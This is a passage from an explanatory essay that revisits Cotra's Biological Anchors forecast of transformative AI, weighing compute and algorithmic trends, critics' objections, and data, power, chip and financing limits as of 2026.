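Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the fourfold rate used in the calculations above. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, and on current trends about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are slightly above 10^27 FLOP, so 10^27 is a reasonable round figure for them.

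Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to credit today's training runs with the algorithmic gains since then. At the disputed rates of 1.6-fold and threefold a year, six years of gains multiply a run's effective compute by 17 or 730. The largest run of 2026 then has an effective compute of 1.7 × 10^28 or 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Anchor | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Shortfall in 2026 if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year | Shortfall in 2026 if they improve threefold a year |
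|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | None | None |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 600-fold | 14-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 180,000-fold | 4,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 1.8 million-fold | 41,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 6 billion-fold | 140 million-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 6 trillion-fold | 140 billion-fold |

The lifetime anchor is the only one whose median today's runs have passed. It started from the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in 32 years. GPT-4 used at least 20 of these lifetimes of compute in 2022, and the largest runs of 2026 use about 1,000. Cotra's final median for the anchor was 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 lifetimes, and today's effective compute is above that at either rate. Transformative AI has not arrived, so one lifetime of brain computation was clearly too low a target for the methods developers have.

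This counts more against the older forecasts, which expected human-level AI once computers matched a brain, than against Cotra's, which gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Her projections reach the effective compute of 2026's largest training runs between about 2028 and 2032, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress used to measure it. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. The model therefore gave at most about a 10% chance that this much compute would be enough, so the absence of transformative AI so far is hardly evidence against it.

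### What AI can do with this much compute

Karnofsky suggested checking whether AI outperforms animals with brains of a similar size. Cotra estimated that a mouse has about 10^12 synapses, and her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 uses about 10^12 parameters for each word, roughly as many as a mouse has synapses, and it can write essays and computer programs. Developers don't publish the sizes of the systems that have since solved famous problems in mathematics, but those systems would have to be about 300 times larger than GPT-4.5 to reach the 3 × 10^14 parameters that Cotra expected a transformative model to have.

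The comparison is loose because mice evolved to survive, not to write. Even so, by Karnofsky's test, Cotra probably overestimated how large a system must be to automate science.

The evolution anchor looks even less plausible as a guide to what research requires. On Cotra's figures, all the nervous systems alive at one time performed about 10^25 FLOP a second, so the largest training run of 2026 used less compute than they performed in two minutes. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed criticisms of the anchor's total of 10^41 FLOP and derived an alternative estimate from thermodynamics. Other critics pointed out that the total leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, so it may not be a safe upper limit even for someone who tried to copy evolution.

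The three neural network anchors assume the same model size but differ in how quickly the model gets feedback. Their medians span seven orders of magnitude, so the compute estimate depends heavily on whether training on quick feedback prepares a model for long tasks.

Cotra predicted well what quick feedback could achieve. In July 2020 she described automating customer-service calls by training a language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning, with people's ratings as the reward. OpenAI later built ChatGPT in much the same way. For programming, she suggested rewarding code that runs without errors and passes tests, which is close to how developers now train models to reason. She thought these methods could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human work, including scheduling, copy-editing and routine coding.

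She thought research might require much slower feedback, but developers have since extended the quick-feedback methods to build systems that prove publishable theorems and solve open problems. That is good evidence that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to long tasks, and a reason to move weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short one. It is weaker evidence about work such as running a company, because a computer can check a proof or a program but not a business strategy.

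### Two meanings of "horizon"

Cotra's effective horizon length describes the feedback a model gets during training. Commentators often confuse it with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks the finished model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats the time a model waits for feedback in training and the length of the tasks it can do as the same quantity. He notes that AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day, and concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor. But that anchor implies that a model trained mostly on quick feedback becomes transformative at around 10^31 FLOP of effective compute, not once it can do tasks lasting a few seconds. No run has reached that level. If a model trained this way can work for hours, the "seconds"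 anchor becomes more plausible.

The two quantities could still be related. If a model needs feedback on day-long tasks before it can do them reliably, progress on METR's measure would require longer training horizons. How closely they are related is an empirical question, and an increase in one doesn't by itself show an increase in the other.

### Why there may be no single requirement

Cotra's formula multiplies the whole training set by one effective horizon length, but developers now combine kinds of training with very different horizons. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from trillions of data points that each last about a second. The model then attempts whole problems in reinforcement learning, and each attempt may run for the equivalent of minutes or hours before the model gets a reward.

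The average horizon depends on the mix of short and long data points. If most last one second and one in a million lasts an hour, the average rises by less than 0.4%. If one in a hundred lasts an hour, it rises to 37 seconds. Cotra began her research inclined to think that long-horizon training would account for most of the compute, since the average is almost four days if even 1% of the data points last a year. By the end she was very uncertain. Developers have quickly increased the share of reinforcement learning since 2024, so the effective horizon of frontier training has probably lengthened, although most of the information in these models still comes from pretraining.

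A model's ability depends less on its size when it can use more compute to answer a question. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A model with 10^12 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token (a word or part of one), so it can use the same amount by producing 1.8 million tokens of reasoning. The model may use those tokens badly, but it can apply as much computation to a problem as a brain does without being as large.

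Developers can also turn slow answers into training data. Cotra described a model that chains many short steps to reach a decision and then learns to produce the final result directly, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Computation first used to produce answers then also counts as part of training.

The size of a training run also doesn't fully determine how good the model will be. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found through costly experiments.

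Developers can therefore reach a given ability through different combinations of pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and answer time. They will tend to choose the cheapest, so a compute requirement based on one fixed combination is likely to be too high. Karnofsky expected AI systems to become gradually less narrow, without a single decisive training run, until some combination of them could automate enough research to be transformative.

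### Does a brain constrain what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote the essay as a series of imaginary arguments with forecasters, ending with Open Philanthropy.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it, and strong AI to follow, by around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and Moravec could plot only the first of these. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had replaced Moravec's biological quantity with a more elaborate one but still could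 not plot the other two.

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either would use it.

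This is a strong objection to taking a compute target from biology, but a much weaker one to measuring progress in FLOP. Larger training runs have usually produced better models since 2020, so it makes sense to ask how much compute a transformative model needs, even if we can't work that out from the brain. Cotra's model measures progress in FLOP and also takes its targets from biology. It correctly predicted that AI would improve with compute, but that doesn't support her choice of anchors.

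Karnofsky defended the model with a more modest claim, that the anchors limit the compute requirement without identifying it. He argued that if a brain-sized network trained by known methods would probably work, the compute needed to train one is a rough upper limit, and any better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew whether such a network would work at all. He suspected that the exact GPT design of the time, if scaled up, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4.

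AI systems have gone far beyond that level, so his guess looks wrong as a forecast of what large neural networks could do. But he was guessing about pretraining alone, and much of the improvement since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Grok 4's modest advantage over smaller models is at least consistent with his guess.

In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy also points out that Yudkowsky can't both deny that the calculation is an upper limit and say that it predictably overestimates the requirement. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then distinguishes his claim that biological estimates provide very little information about the date from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which he bases on his own view of AI and not on those estimates.

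### Would new methods arrive first?

That view rests on how quickly methods change. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models, because nobody knew a standard way to use more compute to make a single model much better. Deep learning was just beginning. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to assume that researchers would keep using the methods of 2020 for another three decades when they had every incentive to find methods that needed less compute.

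He doubted that a steady percentage could describe algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model included. He argued that if the compute required halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to match a professional Go player with only 8 to 16 times the compute that AlphaGo used. He thought this plainly false, because before deep learning, extra compute soon stopped helping. Cotra had distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but forecasters can extrapolate a growth rate only for the steady improvements.

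Yudkowsky chose mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as an example of a change that might invalidate her calculation. He didn't expect the technique to succeed, but said that even an advance of that size would be enough if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Developers now use it widely, and by one estimate, the gain is three- to sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms as a whole have improved threefold a year, much faster than his threshold, though the lower rate of 1.6-fold is only just above it.

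Alexander replies that nothing since 2020 counts as the new paradigm he thought Yudkowsky was predicting. Developers still train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce error, and Alexander considers the extra reasoning time introduced in 2024 too small a change to qualify. But he accepts the logic of the argument that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before 2050, and that both possibilities imply an earlier date than Cotra's.

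Yudkowsky was right that a median of 2050 was too late, but he gave no date of his own. He denied that anyone could give one, and advised planning for two years' warning at most. A funder choosing between 10-year and 30-year investments could not learn from him how much earlier than 2050 the median should be.

He also found the forecast year suspicious. He credits the writer Charles Platt with the rule that forecasters always place strong AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was near 2050. That match is a reason to check her inputs for bias, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

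### How much rests on hardware?

Nostalgebraist objected that the model's elaborate structure hid a simple assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheap enough, even the amount required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable, so a high probability of transformative AI by 2100 follows almost automatically.

He supported this by changing the hardware forecast and leaving everything else alone.

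| Total improvement in computation per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold, close to Cotra's forecast | 78% |

More than half of the model's probability for 2100 depends on better hardware. The other 34 percentage points come from higher spending and better algorithms.

A defender of Cotra's report pointed out that the increases are roughly proportional. Each tenfold improvement adds about six percentage points, as expected from a model that spreads transformative AI across some 20 orders of magnitude of compute. On this view, the anchors mostly set the ends of a wide range and spread the probability fairly evenly between them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which is critical of the report, reached a similar conclusion. After adjusting for slower hardware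 progress and other doubts, it found that the report barely reduced the uncertainty people had before 2020.

That author also thought the corrected forecast should be later, which now looks wrong. Alexander replies to Nostalgebraist that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to become transformative before hardware progress ends. But he agrees that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs, and that Nostalgebraist's brief remark about algorithmic progress mattered more than his main complaint about hardware.

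### Did one number fail, or the hardest part?

Alexander defends Cotra's framework, arguing that it worked but that her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress ruined the result. He argues that the compute requirement mattered less, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave an average close to the medium-horizon anchor. He adds that the choice of horizon makes little difference over the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and that anchor.

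The last claim is too strong. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than half the distance he describes. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, they become affordable 27 years apart, in 2036 and 2063.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic attacked the averaging. Combining several estimates reduces error if they are independent attempts to measure the same thing, or if each describes a realistic possibility. The critic imagined an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible in the middle but includes the Second Coming at one end and the arrival of aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the middle too. The critic saw counting the computation of nematode worms as a similar warning sign. The critic also argued that anyone can extrapolate chip prices, so the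 hard part was estimating the compute requirement, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

The true compute requirement is still unknown, so nobody can say how wrong the estimate was. But if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, and until then training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute would be about 10^32 FLOP. That is some 300 times less than the medium-horizon anchor requires. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra's inputs imply, an error of that size shifts the forecast by about six years. Her error in the growth rate shifts it by nearly two decades over the same twelve orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, Alexander is right that the growth-rate error mattered more.

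If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, the two errors are closer in size. Effective compute at the end of 2028 would be 7 × 10^29 FLOP, so her requirement would be too high by a factor of about 40,000. That error would shift the forecast by almost 12 years, compared with about 15 years for the error in the growth rate. The critic would then have a good case that the requirement was a large part of the failure.

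### A median near 2030 from the same spreadsheet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, recalls going through the spreadsheet for Cotra's model at the time, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050.

A critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. He replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He uses models to express, refine and sometimes correct his judgement, and accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Others doubt that his later forecasts draw much on Cotra's work, because he discarded the biological anchors and used his own estimates of how much compute would be needed.

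Some readers suspect that Cotra had the same freedom to adjust her date. One commenter suggested that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs until the result seemed respectable again. Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it, partly because she had found only one recent measurement of algorithmic progress, and even that rate was far too slow. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast through several other changes, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020.

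The spreadsheet produces 2030 with Kokotajlo's inputs and 2090 with the superforecasters', so it is useful for showing where they disagree, but it isn't evidence for either year. Evidence since then on spending and algorithms supports Kokotajlo's view that Cotra's forecast was too late. The compute requirement is still largely a matter of judgement, so Kokotajlo deserves more credit for predicting an earlier date than for the specific year he chose.

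The choice of anchor matters less while effective compute is growing fast. In the simplified version of Cotra's forecast, the medians of the short-horizon and evolution anchors become affordable 42 years apart. If effective compute kept growing 12-fold a year, the gap would be just over nine years, and even a believer in the evolution anchor would expect transformative AI in the late 2030s. If growth slowed, the choice of anchor would again make a difference of decades.

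## Did data, power or chip supply hold progress back?

The recalculated dates above, like Cotra's model, assume that a company with enough money can always buy the computation it wants. The model limited spending on the final training run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP and let the price of computation fall more slowly late in the century. Until then, hardware improves at a steady exponential rate, as Davidson puts it in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The model had no figures for how many chips factories can make, how much electricity is available to run those chips, or how much text exists to train on.

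A lack of data, power or chips has not yet pushed the compute used in the largest training run below its trend. Chips and memory have been scarce, though, and limits on electricity or finance could slow the growth of training compute before 2030.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimates

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold a year, reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. For each possible limit, the study estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run that supply would allow. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

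| Limit | Possible supply in 2030 | Largest run this allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computer | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

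The delays arise because a model processes data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. More chips let a developer use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them adds little to what the model learns. A run with a fixed deadline therefore has time for only a limited number of steps, which limits how large the run can be. That limit is well above anything the trend in training compute would reach by 2030.

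The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power as the first limit and chip supply as the second. It left open whether anyone would pay the estimated hundreds of billions of dollars for the necessary computers.

Its trend line started from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and reached 8 × 10^26 in 2026. The largest training runs of 2026 are around 10^27 FLOP, so growth has kept up with the trend so far.

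### Why larger models need more text

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find which combination of model size and data gave the best predictions for a given amount of compute. They concluded that model size and data should grow in proportion, so a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of tokens.

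DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on four times as much data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed much less compute to run.

A 2020 study led developers to favour larger models and less data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that study went wrong because it extrapolated from the early stages of training runs. The usual rule since Chinchilla has been about 20 training tokens per parameter.

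Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with N parameters and 20N tokens therefore needs

6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP

Four times the compute is enough to train a model with twice the parameters on twice the text. If training compute grows fourfold a year and is used this way, developers need twice as much text each year.

Cotra had assumed that data needs grow more slowly than model size, with an exponent of 0.8, whereas the Chinchilla result implies an exponent of 1. For her transformative model, with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15 tokens. That is ten times what her formula's constants give and 600 times her published median. The compute still comes to about 10^31 FLOP, the same as the median of her short-horizon anchor, so the result doesn't undermine her compute estimate.

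### How much text is there?

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, one twelfth of what Cotra's model would need under the 20-token rule. Developers could have as little as 100 trillion tokens if they use only existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as much as 3,000 trillion if they can also get private data. The web is expected to grow by only 50% between 2024 and 2030.

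*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training datasets. It forecast that models would be training on roughly the entire stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The 2024 study made the same comparison in terms of compute. The largest known datasets then had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 30 times as many. Using all of them would allow a model 30 times larger, trained with 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. With the need for text doubling every year, developers would be using the whole indexed web in about five years.

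By the 20-token rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens. That is about 12% of the 500 trillion on the indexed web, but much of the web is not worth training on. FineWeb, a public dataset, excludes about 85% of the tokens originally collected for it. Discarding the same share of the indexed web would leave 75 trillion tokens, not much more than a 2026 run requires. Developers can stretch the supply by training on good text more than once.

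Commercial pressure makes the shortage worse. The 20-token rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but companies also pay to run their models, and a smaller model trained on more text costs less per answer. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, must have processed about 16 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues expected this practice to make their dates slightly earlier.

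Images and video could add to the supply of training data. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. This conversion is extremely rough, since the plausible range is 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear how much a model learns about mathematics or law from video.

### Data that models make for themselves

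Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can write a thousand versions of a program, a computer can run the tests, and the developer can keep the versions that pass. These may be better than what the model usually writes, so the next model can learn from them.

The 2024 study estimated how much compute it would take to do this on a large scale. Letting a model reason step by step used about ten times as much compute per answer and improved the answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. On those figures, producing enough data for a model trained with ten times the compute would take about as much compute as the training itself. That would double the total compute needed, which amounts to a delay of six months when compute grows fourfold a year.

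DeepMind used roughly a hundred times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, as it did to train the network. But Epoch AI had not seen anyone apply the method successfully to the main training of a frontier language model, and it left synthetic data out of its forecast. A model that learns mostly from other models' output may also degrade over time, and a checker that makes mistakes will let bad examples into the training data.

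The shift towards reinforcement learning since then has changed which data is scarce. The developer has to supply problems and a way to score answers, but not human-written solutions. A company that has already trained its model on the whole web can still improve it at programming or mathematics if it can find or generate enough hard problems with answers a computer can check.

AI's record in those subjects since 2024 is good evidence that this works. Villalobos and colleagues' window opened in 2026, the year AI solved famous open problems. If progress depended on fresh human text, it should have been slowing by then.

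It is hard to tell whether developers turned to reinforcement learning because text was running out or because it worked. It is a better substitute for more text in some subjects than in others. Human text and judgement are still hard to replace where a computer can't check the answer, as with a legal strategy.

### Electricity

The Llama 3.1 training run used 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 once cooling, networking and other equipment are included, so the run needed 27 megawatts. If growth stayed on trend, a run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1. Epoch AI expected that run to need only about 200 times as much power, or about 6 gigawatts, because more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer training runs by a factor of three. An aluminium smelter, one of the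 facilities that use the most power, uses around 1 gigawatt.

The same method gives roughly 150 megawatts for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2026. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain's demand. The average site would have 540 megawatts, enough for three of 2026's largest training runs at once, but companies need most of their power to serve users and run experiments.

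A 6-gigawatt run in 2030 would need either one exceptional site or about eleven average ones working together. Splitting a run between sites is possible because they can work separately on parts of each batch and exchange results only when the batch is finished. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. If only half of the 50 gigawatts gets built, the run would take about a quarter of that capacity, which is close to the 2024 study's estimate of the share one company could obtain.

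Developers can afford new power plants, but getting power from them can take years. The study estimates that paying for the plants themselves would add about 20% to developers' chip costs, rising to 40% by 2030. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build. But new transmission lines take about ten years in the United States, new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Existing plants have little power to spare. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement avoided a fair share of the grid's costs.

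Grid connection queues are now long almost everywhere. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in queues worldwide, although this includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term.

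Some American developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating power from gas on site. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2030, mostly in the United States, and its satellite images show that construction has started on about a fifth of the American projects. A data centre without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Gas turbines have become scarce too, after orders rose 70% in 2025.

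The IEA's projections are the best sign that power is already restricting growth. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, double today's consumption (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is hardly more than the 950 it projected in April, which was itself close to its 2025 forecast, even though investment had boomed in the meantime. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages of energy equipment and chips kept the near-term projection from rising.

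### Chips and memory

Packaging and memory limit the supply of AI chips more than etching circuits onto silicon wafers does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, needed only about 5% of its wafer capacity for the H100's generation of chip to make all the H100s expected in 2024. But an AI chip needs very fast access to data, so TSMC has to package the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. New packaging plants require specialised equipment and trained staff, and only a few companies make the memory.

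TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to 35,000 a year later, and to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. In the spring of 2026 the IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last at least until the end of 2027.

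Even so, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to match the computing power of 2 million H100s. The 2024 study estimated that 2 million H100s could carry out a training run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP. One quarter's supply of one type of chip would therefore have been enough for a run six times larger than the largest of 2026.

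The developers had enough chips for a larger final training run, but they had other uses for them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that users' demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company short of chips has to choose between training, experiments and paying customers. The shortage probably delayed some products and prevented some experiments, but these effects are hard to measure.

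American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers face a tighter limit than American ones. The controls matter a great deal for which country leads, but less for when the first transformative model arrives, because that depends on the developer with the most compute.

### How the 2024 study compares with 2026

| Quantity | The study's assumption | Later data |
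|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2026 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | About 10^27 FLOP |
| Growth of data centres' power, per year | 15%, United States | 17% in 2025, then about 16% to 2030, world |
| Growth of AI data centres' power, per year | 47%, United States | 50% in 2025, then about 25% to 2030, world |
| Growth in computing power of AI chips made, per year | 1.9- to 2.9-fold | 2.5-fold |

The main reason for concern is in the third row. The IEA expects the electricity used by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, whereas growth of 47% a year would multiply it sevenfold. The 2024 study estimated that the best-supplied American company could devote 8 gigawatts to a training run in 2030. If AI's power supply only triples, that figure falls to about 3.5 gigawatts, enough for a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The comparison is rough, because one forecast covers American capacity and the other covers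 worldwide consumption. But taken at face value, it puts the largest run only about five months behind the trend.

If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the run takes a larger share of the world's chips every year. Its share would have to grow more than sixfold between 2026 and 2030. Runs could last about twice as long, which would halve the increase, and today's share is small enough to leave room for the rest. The median estimate in the 2024 study, 9 × 10^29 FLOP, leaves room for about one more year of growth after 2030. But the share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, the largest run can grow only as fast as chip production.

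### Borrowed money

Cotra also modelled a limit on spending, which Epoch AI's study left out. She based her ceiling on a government project costing 1% of GDP a year. The capital spending of the five largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. That would bring it to at least $700 billion, or more than 2% of American GDP, which is over twice the share Cotra assumed. But the money pays for many competing projects and for ordinary cloud computing, so no single project has come near her ceiling.

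Companies can no longer pay for their AI spending out of their profits. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). This is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the same maker's chips. If the AI company then fails to earn enough, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Interest rates have also risen,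 partly because of the conflict in the Middle East, and investors have repeatedly changed their minds about how much AI companies will earn.

The Bank is warning about financial stability, not forecasting a fall in AI investment. Its warning matters to forecasters because funding could tighten quickly. Lenders can change their minds in a week, whereas power lines and packaging plants take years to build, so their capacity in 2028 is already fairly predictable. The limits also affect each other. A data centre that waits two years for a grid connection earns nothing in the meantime, and the Bank lists uncertainty about the pace of construction among the causes of recent swings in share prices.

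Staying on trend would be expensive even for these companies. The five average about $140 billion each in capital spending in 2026, for everything they do. The computers for a single run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, although the owner could use them for other work afterwards.

### What a slowdown around 2030 would do to the forecast

Growth in training compute could slow in two stages. It would fall from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year once training runs could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. If spending then stopped growing faster than the economy, better hardware and ordinary economic growth would together increase compute about 1.5-fold a year.

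The next table applies these rates to the simplified version of Cotra's model. In every case, training compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and more slowly afterwards. The calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress. The last row assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that algorithmic progress depends on compute, so it slows in proportion to compute growth, from threefold a year to 1.4-fold.

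| Yearly growth after 2030 | Medium-horizon anchor, algorithms improving threefold | Medium-horizon anchor, algorithms improving 1.6-fold | Long-horizon anchor, algorithms improving threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute still fourfold | 2031 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Compute 2.5-fold | 2031 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Compute 1.5-fold | 2031 | 2038 | 2036 |
| Compute 1.5-fold, algorithms slow in proportion | 2031 | 2043 | 2042 |

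In the first column, the slowdown comes too late to matter because the anchor's median compute requirement is almost affordable by 2030. In the other two, it delays the forecast by one year if compute growth slows to the rate of chip production, and by two to four years if spending levels off while algorithms keep improving. Delays of eight or nine years appear only if algorithmic progress slows as well. The forecast therefore depends more on the disputed link between compute and algorithmic progress than on the exact year in which power or chips run short.

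A slowdown would also change how a forecast spreads its probability over time. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute rises tenfold about every 11 months. In the last row of the first column, a tenfold rise would take more than three years. Someone who, like Cotra, spreads their probability over many orders of magnitude of compute should therefore expect the yearly chance of transformative AI to fall by about 70% after the slowdown. A large part of their probability would fall before the early 2030s, and the rest would be spread over decades.

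### Which limits have been binding?

AI developers have worked around the limits on data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated those limits correctly, but the methods they named as possible solutions, above all synthetic data, arrived in time for mathematics and programming. A data shortage may still hold back skills that can't be checked automatically.

Chip and memory supply has limited companies so far, since they would have bought more at the going price. The shortage has not kept the largest training run below its trend, and at 2026 growth rates it need not do so until about 2031.

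A lack of power already delays individual data centres, and it will probably be the first physical constraint on the largest training runs, towards the end of the decade.

A lack of money has not held progress back, since investors have paid for each increase so far. That could change at any time, and if investors lost confidence, chip orders and power projects would slow too.

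## What have AI systems done since 2022, against what was predicted?

The largest training runs have stayed on trend, so developers got roughly the computation that forecasters expected in 2024. The results surprised most people who had recorded predictions. Forecasts of mathematical ability and company revenue were far too low. Some forecasts, including several for coding, were too high, and events have run somewhat behind the aggressive scenario *AI 2027*.

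### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

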